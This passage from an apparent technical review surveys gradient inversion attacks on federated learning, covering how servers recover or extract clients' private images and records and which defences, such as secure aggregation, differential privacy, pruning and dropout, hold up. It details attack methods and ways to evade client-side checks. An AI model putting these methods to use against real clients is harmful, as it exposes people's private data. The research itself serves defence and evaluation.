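| CIFAR-10, B = 64 | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, B = 128 | 81.6% | 0.0% |
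| Fashion-MNIST, B = 64 | 100% | 46.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, B = 128 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| HARUS, B = 256 | 14.7% | 18.6% |

The mirrored scheme offers no protection on HARUS, the phone sensor dataset. Its weights cancel the average input only if the features have similar averages, as the pixels of CIFAR-10 do. The sensor features have quite different averages, so some neurons still fire rarely.

### What random weights allow in theory

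Wang, Lee and Lei (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, show that a server can recover a small batch from one gradient of a suitable random network, without any training. They start with a network that has one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron j has random weights wⱼ, and its output weight has the gradient

gⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wⱼ · xᵢ)

up to a constant factor. Here σ is the activation function and rᵢ is the error in the network's prediction for example i. The server knows every wⱼ, so each gⱼ is a measurement of the same hidden batch from a different random direction.

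The server can estimate sums of products of input values from suitable averages of these measurements. Products of pairs aren't enough to identify the examples, because different inputs can give the same sums. For example, if the prediction errors are equal, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same sums as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In both cases, the squared first values add up to 1, the squared second values add up to 1, and the products of first and second values add up to 0.

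Products of three values distinguish the two pairs of inputs. The cubed first values add up to 1 for the first pair, but to 0.216 − 0.512 = −0.296 for the second. The sums of these products for all triples of features form a three-dimensional array called a tensor. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, there is only one way to split this tensor into the contributions of individual examples. For ReLU, whose third-order term averages to zero, the method uses products of four values.

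The main theorem needs several conditions:

- The hidden layer's weights are independent and normally distributed, and all output weights are equal.
- The inputs have length 1, and none is a weighted sum of the others.
- The activation function isn't linear or quadratic. With a linear one, the gradient reveals only a single weighted sum of all the inputs.
- The width m is well above the number of input features d.
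- The batch size is at most of the order of d^(1/4), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

Under these conditions, the typical error shrinks in proportion to √(d/m), so halving it takes four times as many neurons. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so the guarantee applies to small batches. The main experiments were even smaller, with two artificial inputs and 5,000 neurons.

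The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary image classifier with Kaiming weights, convolutions and randomly chosen output weights. Wang, Lee and Lei extend the result to deeper networks, partly by letting the server choose weights that preserve the input. For a passive server, they discuss random layers wide enough not to lose information, but the error can grow if those layers are hard to invert accurately.

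Wang, Lee and Lei's result is most useful for interpreting failed attacks. Gradient matching is NP-complete in general, even for one example, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore think earlier attacks more likely failed because the search was hard than because the gradient lacked information. Their proof supports that view for wide, shallow networks with small batches, but not for every architecture.

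### What changes during training

Training makes the weights depend on the data, so proofs that assume independent random weights no longer apply. It also usually makes each example's gradient much smaller. For example, when the predicted probability of the correct class rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's logit goes from −0.9 to −0.01.

For a single example, a smaller gradient doesn't necessarily carry less information. If the whole gradient shrinks by the same factor, cosine distance and the ratio of weight to bias gradients stay the same. Small gradients mainly cause problems when the attack uses Euclidean distance, when numerical precision is limited, or when noise has been added to the gradients.

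Training shrinks the gradients of some examples much more than others, so an example that the model still gets wrong can dominate the batch's aggregated gradient. This fits GradInversion's better results on images with large gradients. It also suggests that, once a model is trained, typical examples may be harder to recover than unusual or mislabelled ones.

Training also changes which neurons fire, and this affects each attack differently. In the ReLU network that Bouros and Liavas trained for 20 epochs, for example, the shortage of active neurons described earlier weakened their attack but not the Cocktail Party Attack. Their results also show that data can be recovered from large batches after training, not only when the weights are random.

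In early tests, reconstruction quality declined gradually as the network trained. Wang, Deng and colleagues attacked a LeNet-5 after 1, 5 and 10 epochs of training on CIFAR-100. The reconstructions became noisier, but the objects were still recognisable even after 100 epochs. Images that the network had trained on were no easier to recover than images it had never seen.

That finding conflicts with Wei and colleagues' view that these attacks work mainly because the model overfits its training data. Their evidence was that they could attack larger images after doubling the number of filters in every convolutional layer. But wider layers also give the attacker more gradient entries, which could explain the result without overfitting. The success of attacks on untrained networks, which can't have memorised anything, also counts against their view.

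Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested attacks at five stages of training, using single images that the model hadn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 12% with its initial normal weights to 95% when fully trained. The two-stage attack averaged 32.98 dB across the stages, compared with 28.32 dB for AGIC, the best of the older attacks. The 47.74 dB at the start is therefore not typical of training as a whole. If the average includes it, the other four stages averaged about 29 dB.

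The face classifier started from transferred weights, and its accuracy rose from 1% to 77% over the five stages. The two-stage attack averaged a PSNR of 14.38 dB across these stages, compared with 12.43 dB for Geiping and colleagues' attack. The scores didn't fall steadily, and at 23% accuracy the two-stage attack dipped to about the level of Geiping and colleagues' attack or slightly below it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues attribute the dip partly to faces that appear in slightly the wrong place, which PSNR penalises heavily.

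The fully trained face classifier was easier to attack than an untrained one with normal weights, as measured by LPIPS, where a lower score means a closer reconstruction. The two-stage attack scored 0.292 on the trained network and 0.445 on the untrained one, and Geiping and colleagues' attack scored 0.407 and 0.902. The trained network had started from different weights, so this doesn't isolate the effect of training, but clients can't assume that joining late protects them.

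These tests used one image at a time, so they provide little evidence about large batches. CAFE's tests during training used larger batches, but the weights changed very little in most of them.

### Is any initialisation safe?

No study has found starting weights that resist every attack. The 2026 attack overcame much of the protection that normal weights seemed to give single CIFAR-10 images against the 2020 attack.

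Weights that hinder one attack may do nothing against another. Mirrored weights prevent isolation on CIFAR-10, but they would probably do little to stop SPEAR, because they produce a firing pattern close to the one SPEAR assumes for an untrained network. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi didn't test this.

None of the initialisation studies proves safety, which would require a limit on what any method, including those not yet invented, could recover from the gradient. For wide, shallow networks with normally distributed weights, Wang, Lee and Lei prove that training data can be recovered from the gradients of small batches.

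## What changes if the server alters the model to extract data?

A passive server has to work with the network the participants agreed to train. Whether a neuron isolates one example, or an internal representation keeps enough detail to rebuild a photograph, depends on choices people made for other reasons. A malicious server makes those choices itself. Each client honestly computes its gradient from its private data and the weights it received, so the server can send weights that make the data easy to recover from the gradient, even if the model classifies poorly in that round.

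### Four ways to make a gradient easier to separate

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) lets the server insert fully connected layers near the network's input. The inserted neurons all measure the same property of an image, such as its brightness, but each starts to fire at a different level. The gradients of two neighbouring neurons then differ only by the contributions of images whose brightness lies between their two levels. If there is exactly one such image, subtracting one gradient from the other isolates its contribution, and the usual ratio recovers the image exactly. No neuron has to fire for one example alone, so the convex-hull bound doesn't apply. Images that are too similar in brightness fall between the same two levels, so the attack recovers only a blend of them.

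In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) keep the architecture but skew a layer's weights so that a typical example leaves most neurons inactive. More neurons then fire for only one example. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, these "trap weights" recover about half of a batch of 100 with 1,000 neurons, and a smaller share of larger batches. In an image classifier, the convolutional layers must also pass the image through unchanged. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARES* that passing inputs through unchanged works only if they have no negative values, since ReLU discards those, and that standard preprocessing centres pixel values on zero.

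*Fishing for User Data* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that targets a single example instead of separating the whole batch. The server alters the final layer so that one example's gradient outweighs all the others, then runs ordinary gradient matching as if the batch contained only that example. Batch size therefore matters little, but the attack recovers only one image at a time and still has the limitations of gradient matching.

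LOKI (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gets around secure aggregation. The server sends each client a different version of the model, designed so that each client's contribution ends up in a different part of the summed update. Adding the updates therefore doesn't mix the clients' contributions, and the server can tell which client each recovered image came from. LOKI inserts extra layers too.

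In *Scale-MIA* (2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues reran two of these attacks on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. They counted an image as recovered if its PSNR was above 18 dB, meaning the typical pixel is off by less than 13% of the full range. *Robbing the Fed* recovered 83% of the images and LOKI 71%, each in a single round. The mean PSNR for *Robbing the Fed* was 104 dB. When Gong and colleagues ran the same attack on the same dataset and batch size without letting it insert its own layers, the mean was 15 dB. The networks and averages may differ in other ways, but most of the gap probably comes from the freedom to change the architecture.

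### Attacks that keep the agreed architecture

Clients normally agree on the architecture in advance, so an extra layer is easy to notice. Shi and colleagues' attack, Scale-MIA, instead uses the fully connected layers that many classifiers already have near the output. It sorts the internal representations much as *Robbing the Fed* sorts images. A decoder network that the server has already trained on auxiliary images then turns each recovered representation into a picture.

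On CIFAR-10, with 1,024 neurons in the attacked layer, Scale-MIA recovered 93% of the images in a batch of 64, 85% in a batch of 256 and 48% in a batch of 1,024, again in one round. If images fell into 1,024 intervals at random, about 78% of a batch of 256 and 37% of a batch of 1,024 would each have an interval to themselves. The reported rates are somewhat higher, perhaps because a blend dominated by one image can still pass the 18 dB threshold. With five local training steps under FedAvg, the recovery rate for a batch of 256 fell only from 85% to 80%.

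The server doesn't need many auxiliary images. In tests on another network at B = 64, cutting them from 50,000 to 500 left the recovery rate at 91% and lowered PSNR from 29.1 to 24.9 dB. Their content matters more. With a decoder trained on 500 photographs of monarch butterflies, the attack recovered 79% of the images in batches of 256 photographs of a different kind of butterfly, but only 47% when the batches showed frogs.

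Shi and colleagues describe Scale-MIA as requiring no change to the architecture, but it needs two consecutive fully connected layers. They acknowledge that some ResNets and vision transformers have only one, so the attacker would have to add another.

Gong and colleagues' attack, ARES, needs neither a decoder nor auxiliary images. It treats a recovered representation as an incomplete set of measurements of the image, then searches for the image that fits those measurements with the fewest frequency components. This works because natural images compress well into a small number of frequency components. The server chooses weights that keep the measurements informative. The table gives the researchers' PSNR results in decibels for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

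| Attack | B = 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 92.27 | 90.47 | 37.08 |
| Scale-MIA | 28.52 | 28.53 | 27.06 |
| *Robbing the Fed*, no added layers | 17.35 | 17.20 | 15.08 |
| Trap weights | 13.55 | 13.03 | 13.51 |
| Fishing (one image per batch) | 12.08 | 12.36 | 12.36 |

ARES clearly does best. Its mean of 37 dB at B = 256 probably averages some almost perfect images with many failures, so it doesn't represent the typical result. Gong and colleagues show recovery rates only in graphs, but report that the rate at B = 256 was about seven times that of trap weights. Their formula predicts that attacking two layers of 1,024 neurons each would recover more than 80% of a batch of 384.

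The theoretical guarantee for ARES is weaker than it appears. Gong and colleagues convert a maximum mean squared error of about 0.25 into a minimum PSNR of 54 dB. That conversion is correct for pixel values from 0 to 255, but their analysis assumes inputs scaled to a variance of 1. For pixels between 0 and 1, the same error gives only 6 dB, which is no better than noise. The evidence for ARES therefore comes from its experiments, which used two small four-layer networks.

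Gong and colleagues also combined ARES with LOKI's method of sending each client a different model. With ten clients and 640 images in total, the mean PSNR under secure aggregation was 51.9 dB. They tested FedAvg only with local batches of eight.

### Why a recovered record needs a certificate

Blended table rows, unlike blended photographs, can easily pass for real ones. Suppose one person is 30 and works 20 hours a week, and another is 50 and works 60. Averaging the two rows gives a 40-year-old who works 40 hours, which looks like an ordinary record but matches neither person.

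An earlier method by Vero and colleagues repeats a gradient-matching attack ten to thirty times and uses the agreement between runs to estimate how reliable each recovered value is. Diana and colleagues object that this is slow and gives no guarantee. Their April 2026 attack, VGIA, can certify that a recovered record is real.

VGIA divides the space of possible records into slices and computes each slice's contribution to the gradient in each of several rounds. The certificate relies on the model changing between rounds, which changes the sensitivities. With the inputs (2, 5) and (4, 1) from earlier, a slice containing only the first might contribute (0.6, 1.5) in one round and (0.4, 1.0) in the next, which differ in size but are both multiples of (2, 5). A slice containing both inputs might contribute (1.0, 1.6) and then (1.2, 1.2), which point in different directions. A contribution that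 keeps its direction therefore indicates a single record. Diana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their version of this test is wrong with probability zero, although rounding errors can still cause occasional mistakes.

In a test on 2,048 records from ACS Income, a US census dataset, VGIA recovered every record in 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12. The test used a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. VGIA also recovers the value the model is learning to predict, in this case a person's income. The server needed the range of each feature but had no auxiliary records.

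They compared VGIA with their own 2025 attack, CTP, which also divides the records into slices but can't detect whether a slice contains one record or several. CTP keeps dividing until the slices reach a minimum width chosen by the attacker. Even with the ideal width, which a real attacker wouldn't know, CTP needed 20 rounds to recover everything. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and an attacker couldn't tell them apart. If the width was too large, about 8% of its results remained false however long it ran. On a set of house sales whose records lie closer together, CTP recovered at most 1,000 correct records and produced about 420 false ones, while VGIA again recovered every record within 11 rounds.

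CTP finds more correct records than VGIA in the early rounds, so certification puts an attacker who can stay only briefly at a disadvantage. Both attacks need the same client to return gradients on the same complete dataset round after round. That is plausible for a hospital but much less so for a phone, which may take part only once.

### How much does tampering add?

Most of these attacks use different networks from the passive ones, so their scores don't show how much the tampering contributed. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi made a direct comparison by running the same recover-and-subtract procedure on the same two-layer network, first with untouched random weights and then with parameters altered to make each subtraction more likely to expose another example. In one altered version the server guesses how the data are distributed, and in the other it uses a single auxiliary batch from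 the same dataset. All three versions take one round.

| Dataset and batch size | Passive | Altered, no auxiliary data | Altered, one auxiliary batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, B = 256 | 21.5% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, B = 400 | 1.0% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| HARUS (phone sensor records), B = 300 | 9.1% | 11.0% | 100% |

On HARUS, altering the parameters without auxiliary data made almost no difference. Without that data, the server assumes that the features are nearly independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, which describes sensor readings poorly. With an auxiliary batch, the attack fully recovered HARUS batches of up to 512 examples. Access to similar data can therefore matter as much as the ability to alter the model.

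The next table lists the main published results, including the reruns described above. The recovery rates aren't strictly comparable, because some studies require an exact match and others only a recognisable image.

| Attack | Change to the model | Data and batch size | Rounds | Auxiliary data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robbing the Fed* | Added layers | CIFAR-10, 256 | 1 | Yes | 83% |
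| Trap weights | Weights | 100 examples | 1 | Yes | About 50% |
| Fishing | Weights | CIFAR-10, 256 | Several | Yes | One image, at 12 dB |
| LOKI | Added layers, different for each client | CIFAR-10, 256 | 1 | Yes | 71% |
| Scale-MIA | Weights | CIFAR-10, 256 | 1 | Yes | 85% |
| ARES | Weights | CIFAR-10, 256 | 1 | No | Mean of 37 dB |
| VGIA | Weights | ACS Income, 2,048 | 11 | Feature ranges only | 100% |
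| Recover and subtract, altered | Mainly biases | ImageNet, 300 | 1 | No | 98% |
| Recover and subtract, altered | Mainly biases | HARUS, 512 | 1 | One batch | 100% |

For the passive case, these results show that a large batch doesn't by itself stop gradients from carrying individual records. With suitable weights, the gradients of an ordinary fully connected layer can reveal hundreds or thousands of records exactly. The results also show that a passive server usually lacks neurons that fire at the right levels to separate the examples.

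Results from attacks that alter the model are a poor estimate of how much a passive server would recover. On Fashion-MNIST, they would overestimate it by a factor of about 100. A server that had behaved honestly also couldn't apply these attacks to its stored gradients later, because the altered model produces different gradients from the honest one. A malicious server has to send its altered model to the victim, whereas a passive server can try to recover data every round without leaving a trace.

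### Can clients detect an altered model?

In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024), Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues proposed a measure, D-SNR, that a client can use to check whether one example dominates its gradient, as it does in the Fishing attack. They then built SEER, an attack designed to pass that check. The server trains the model together with a secret decoder. The resulting gradient looks ordinary, but the decoder can extract an image from it. The image is one with a property known only to the server, such as being unusually dark, and usually only one image in the batch has that property.

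In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) report that D-SNR misses even some earlier attacks, including *Robbing the Fed*, and can raise false alarms. They also describe Wang and Li's objection, in *Hear No Evil* (2025), that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which can destabilise federated training and which many newer architectures no longer use.

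Carletti and colleagues developed three checks that a client can run without changing the training protocol:

- **The weights.** The client looks for fully connected layers in which many neurons are nearly identical or multiples of one another, the weights take only a few values, or the biases are in perfect order or evenly spaced. Ordinary training almost never produces these patterns.
- **The losses.** The client compares the new model's losses on its own data with those of the model it last trained. A sudden jump, especially for a few examples, is suspicious.
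- **The gradients.** The client makes the same comparison for the size of each example's gradient. SEER makes these gradients unusually small.

The checks were tested on four attacks: Scale-MIA, SEER, a 2024 attack that pairs up neurons so that only one of each pair can fire, and Geminio (2025), which lets the server describe the images it wants in words, such as "human faces". The checks caught every attack in all 22 tested combinations of attack, dataset and number of clients, whether the attack came early, midway or late in training.

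False alarms occurred in at most 0.2% of honest rounds in 18 of the 22 combinations. The two highest rates were 33.9% and 24.3%, both with ten clients. Carletti and colleagues call the rates very low across all configurations, which is hard to accept for these two. At 33.9%, a client that took part in all 200 rounds would wrongly stop training about 68 times. Stricter conditions for raising an alarm reduced the two rates to 4.1% and 3.7% and still caught nearly every attack. However, a rate of 4.1% would mean about eight false alarms over the same 200 rounds.

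A client that has missed several rounds might mistake ordinary training progress for tampering, so the researchers also tested detection of SEER and Geminio with only 30% of clients taking part in each round. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of honest and altered models and 0.5 for guessing, stayed between 0.989 and 0.999.

These results contradict the claims of stealth made for the four attacks. However, Carletti and colleagues ran the attackers' published code with its original settings, so none of the attacks was designed to avoid these checks. The checks' perfect score therefore doesn't show how well they would detect an attacker who knew about them. The researchers expect that future attackers will have to leave the architecture unchanged and make the altered model behave like the one the client last trained.

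The tests didn't include ARES, VGIA or the altered version of the recover-and-subtract attack. ARES and VGIA both use many neurons that respond to the same quantity, the kind of pattern the weight check looks for. The recover-and-subtract attack mainly changes biases and leaves the weights random, so it's less clear whether that check would detect it. Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the model they receive without checking it.

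Shi and colleagues argue that altered weights are hardest to recognise at the start of training, because unaltered starting weights can also look arbitrary and a new client has no earlier model of its own to compare them with. Carletti and colleagues have such a client compare the model with a randomly initialised one, but their main tests began in the second round.

Other signs may be visible only over time or across clients. *Poison to Detect* (2026) proposes ways for a client to detect on its own that a server is repeatedly making the model overfit to that client's data. Two clients could detect an attack like LOKI by comparing the models they received, since an honest server would have sent them the same one.

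The checks take little time on powerful hardware. For a ResNet-18 on a data-centre graphics card, the weight check took 0.2 seconds, the loss check 1.4 seconds and the gradient check 10.5 seconds. Carletti and colleagues didn't report times for a phone, where the gradient check in particular would take much longer.

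## Which defences reduce large-batch leakage?

Checking the model can protect a client from tampering, but even if the model is untouched, the client still has to send an update that depends on its data. The client can hide its update inside a sum, limit how much any one record affects it, or distort it in the hope that attacks fail. Only limiting each record's influence protects against every possible attack, and it can greatly reduce accuracy.

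### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation adds random masks to the gradients, and the masks cancel when the server sums them. Suppose two phones have gradient entries of 0.4 and 0.1 and agree on the random number 7.3. The first adds it and sends 7.7, the second subtracts it and sends −7.2, and the server can recover only their sum, 0.5. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap round, so each masked value looks completely random.

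*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) introduced a protocol that still works if up to a third of users drop out. It multiplies communication by 1.73 for 1,024 users with about a million values each, and by 1.98 for 16,384 users with about 17 million values each. In a 2017 version, each client's work grew in proportion to the number of participants, but *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced this growth to a power of the logarithm of that number.

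With secure aggregation, the server still receives the sum of the clients' gradients. If 50 clients each compute a gradient on 20 images at the same weights, the server gets the gradient of a batch of 1,000. Against a passive server, secure aggregation therefore protects the images about as well as a batch of 1,000 would. SPEAR++ has only worked on much smaller batches, but the Cocktail Party Attack has produced noisy reconstructions from batches of that size.

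The protection also depends on how many clients are honest. A server that controls 49 of the 50 can subtract their gradients from the sum, leaving the gradient of the remaining client's batch of 20. *VFEFL* (2025) requires at least two honest clients. *DisAgg* (2026) guarantees that a coalition of limited size, including the server, learns nothing about the honest clients' updates beyond their sum. Both assume an honest-but-curious server.

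*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) also proves its protocol secure against a malicious server. The proof covers a server that cheats during aggregation, but it doesn't restrict which model the server sends out, and LOKI exploits this gap. Protocols for malicious servers can also require honest behaviour during setup. For example, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) assumes that clients register their encryption keys honestly before the protections begin.

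*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses one form of tampering, in which the server alters the model so that only one client has a non-zero value at certain positions in the update, and the sum there is that client's own value. Its protocol releases an entry only if at least t honest clients contributed to it, but it also reveals which entries of each client's update are non-zero. The paper says this poses little threat. A footnote by McMahan and colleagues suggests otherwise for some text models, where the non-zero positions reveal which words the user typed.

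### Clipping, noise and epsilon

The usual method of differentially private training is DP-SGD. It first computes each example's gradient separately and clips any that is longer than a limit C, scaling it down to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ to every entry, where σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping limits how far one example can move the sum, and the noise hides movements of that size.

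The privacy parameter epsilon (ε) measures how well it hides them. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible results. A training procedure M is differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, and ignoring δ, adding or removing one person's record makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, write that meaningful protection against membership inference needs an ε of about 1.

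The factor e^ε grows very quickly. At ε = 23 it is nearly ten billion, so the formula would allow an attacker to go from a random guess among everyone on Earth to certainty. At ε = 1,000 it is about 10⁴³⁴, so the formula rules out almost nothing an attacker would want to know about a person.

The definition above protects one example. If a patient has ten scans in the dataset, an ε of 1 per scan guarantees only an ε of about 10 for the patient. To protect everything a client holds, the protocol has to clip the client's whole update and add enough noise to hide it, which generally reduces accuracy further.

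Who adds the noise also matters. In central differential privacy, the server receives the true updates and adds noise before releasing the model. This protects clients from people who see the model, but not from the server, which is the attacker in gradient inversion. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its update before sending it, so the guarantee holds even if the server is malicious.

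Local noise adds up, however. Suppose hiding one contribution takes noise with a standard deviation of 10. If 100 clients each add that much, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of 100. With secure aggregation, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of just 1, and the sum has the required 10. This works only if enough clients add their share.

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes another compromise, in which three servers hold secret shares of both the updates and the noise. Each server has two of the three shares, so any two could reconstruct an update if they colluded.

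### A limit on every reconstruction attack

Hayes and colleagues also derived a bound on how often any reconstruction attack on DP-SGD can succeed. They assume an attacker who knows the model, all the training data except one example, and every noisy gradient. In their main setting the attacker also has a shortlist of n equally likely candidates for the missing example, and succeeds by picking the right one. A random guess succeeds with probability κ = 1/n. If every training step uses the whole dataset, their bound after T steps becomes

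γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ten candidates, 100 steps and σ = 20, the attacker's chance rises from 10% to at most 22%. With σ = 5, it could reach 76%.

The number of other examples in the batch doesn't appear in the formula. The attacker already knows those examples and can subtract their gradients, so mixing gradients provides none of the protection. A large batch helps only with accuracy, because the same amount of noise has less effect on the average gradient.

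To test the bound, the researchers retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10. Their best attack came very close to the bound. The classifier's accuracy was 61.88% at ε = 1, 89.09% at ε = 10 and 91.27% at ε = 100, compared with 93.91% without privacy. Training a whole network privately from scratch would probably reduce accuracy more.

They also found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk, because at the same ε, batches that cover more of the dataset can leave each example more exposed. In tests on MNIST with ε fixed at 4 and ten candidates, the bound on attack success was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data, and their attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99% of the data, the bound was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time.

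### What attacks recover through weak noise

An attacker without a shortlist needs much weaker noise to succeed. Hayes and colleagues' gradient-matching attack began to work well on CIFAR-10 somewhere between ε = 1,000 and ε = 10,000.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues found something similar for faces when they ran their two-stage attack on single CelebA-HQ images, using a partly trained ResNet-18. Some facial attributes were still visible at an ε of around 1,000, and leakage was greater at around 10,000. Clipping without noise made reconstructions much worse early in training, but less so later, when fewer gradients exceed the clipping limit.

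All of their defence tests used a batch size of 1. They chose this as the worst case and expect defences to work better on larger batches. This expectation is plausible for gradient matching, but they didn't test it.

Bouros and Liavas tested noise on batches of 32 images. They clipped each example's gradient to length 1 and added Gaussian noise. In their network with three fully connected layers, at least some CIFAR-10 images remained recognisable with noise of up to about the same energy as the clipped gradient (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB). In VGG-16, some ImageNet images remained recognisable with noise of up to about 32 times the gradient's energy (−15 dB).

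An attack can succeed under this much noise, probably because the noise is spread evenly over millions of gradient entries, while the images' contributions lie in a few directions. The attacks that search the space of blends were generally more robust to noise than the Cocktail Party Attack.

These results are weak evidence against differential privacy because so little noise was added. The noise multipliers at the two thresholds were only 0.0046 and 0.00256, and a multiplier of 1 would add more than 200 times as much noise. By the standard analysis of Gaussian noise, a single upload would have an ε of roughly 25,000 at the first multiplier and 78,000 at the second. The models also weren't trained with this noise, so the study doesn't measure how much it would reduce accuracy.

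### Pruning and other distortions

Pruning sets some gradient entries to zero, usually the smallest. Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested three versions on faces: ordinary magnitude pruning; Soteria, which chooses entries by how much they reveal about the internal representation; and OUTPOST, which adapts its protection during training. The reconstructed example face still had a PSNR of 21 to 22 dB when magnitude pruning or Soteria removed half of the entries. When they removed 70%, the PSNR fell to about 17 dB, but the face was still visible. OUTPOST worked better at moderate pruning rates but grew weaker as training progressed.

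How well pruning seems to work depends heavily on the attack. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) compares several defences on CIFAR-10, using a training batch size of 16 and a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which CI-Net needs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the SSIM of the reconstructions, where a lower SSIM means better protection.

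| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, Geiping and colleagues' attack | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.470 | 0.987 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.66% | 0.037 | 0.851 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.001 | 87.09% | 0.421 | 0.944 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.004 | 85.06% | 0.046 | 0.293 |
| Soteria | 89.20% | 0.189 | 0.412 |
| OUTPOST | 61.68% | 0.039 | 0.940 |
| NODE, cosine similarity 0.2 | 90.30% | 0.031 | 0.242 |
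| NODE, cosine similarity 0.1 | 89.31% | 0.030 | 0.079 |

Pruning 90% of the gradient entries seems to stop the 2020 attack but does very little against CI-Net. The Soteria result is hard to trust, because on a second similarity measure in the same paper, CI-Net's reconstructions score no worse with Soteria (0.986) than with no defence (0.984). Soteria also took 9,349 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 84 without a defence, 99 with pruning and 103 with NODE.

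NODE is Ren and Zhang's own defence. It adds noise at right angles to the true gradient, scaled so that the uploaded gradient always has the same cosine similarity to the true one. At a similarity of 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the true gradient. Because the noise shrinks with the gradient, it interferes less with the end of training than noise of a fixed size does.

More broadly, the paper treats all these defences as functions applied to the gradient, with one condition for convergence and one for safety. The safety condition is based on the distance between the private image and any image that would produce the altered gradient exactly. This condition is too weak to guarantee privacy, because adding the same long vector to every gradient could satisfy it, yet a server that knew the vector could subtract it.

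Ren and Zhang also state that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD with comparable noise, as long as no example's gradient is too long relative to the average. This can't be true under the standard definition of differential privacy. The length of NODE's upload is always a fixed multiple of the true gradient's length, so the upload reveals that length exactly. If adding one person's record changes the length, a server that has both possible datasets can determine with certainty which one the client used. NODE's results are promising, but they come from tests against existing attacks, none of which was designed to exploit its known angle. The fake gradients proposed with CAFE have the same weakness.

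### Dropout and added privacy layers

How well dropout protects against leakage can depend heavily on whether the attack is adapted to it. The attacker doesn't know which neurons dropout switched off for each example, so the guessed image's gradient comes from a different network and never properly matches the real one.

*Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) presents an attack that estimates both the image and which neurons dropout switched off. The table gives SSIM for single images, and a higher SSIM means a closer reconstruction. The standard attack is from Geiping and colleagues.

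| Network, data and dropout rate | Standard attack, no dropout | Standard attack, dropout | Adapted attack, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 10% | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 25% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10, 25% | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

With the adapted attack, the networks with dropout leaked at least as much as those without it.

Dropout makes larger batches harder to reconstruct because the attacker has to estimate which neurons were dropped for each image. On a small vision transformer, the adapted attack's SSIM fell below 0.6 at dropout rates of 50% or more with batches of at least four. Scheliga and colleagues advise against such rates because they harm accuracy, but in their own CIFAR-10 results this transformer was more accurate with 50% dropout (67.01%) than with none (64.47%). Accuracy was 70.83% at a rate of 25% and collapsed only at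 75%, to 45.08%. The largest batch they tested was 16.

Dropout can help an analytic attack. Scheliga and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout after the first fully connected layer made it easier to recover data from larger batches. This makes sense because switching off neurons at random leaves more of them active for only one example. They suggest removing the biases to stop such attacks, but an attacker could still recover an isolated image, except for its contrast.

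The same group had earlier proposed PRECODE, an added module that randomises the network's internal representation. The dropout paper doesn't test PRECODE, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could estimate or avoid this randomness too. Scheliga and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture can't be relied on alone. Starting weights that seem to hinder one attack can't be relied on alone either.

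### Mixing the gradients more thoroughly

Eloul, Silavong and colleagues, in *Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy*, try to make the examples in a batch harder to separate without adding any noise. They start from a weakness of the cross-entropy loss. In an untrained classifier with ten classes, an example's sensitivity is about −0.9 at the output for its own class and 0.1 at every other output. For a batch of two images with different labels, the ratio of weight to bias gradients at the first image's output is

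(−0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂) / (−0.9 + 0.1) = 1.125x₁ − 0.125x₂

The ratio is the first image with a faint negative of the second. With thousands of classes, as in a face dataset the researchers used, the second image almost disappears. If both images have the same label, their sensitivities are equal and the ratio is the average of the two images.

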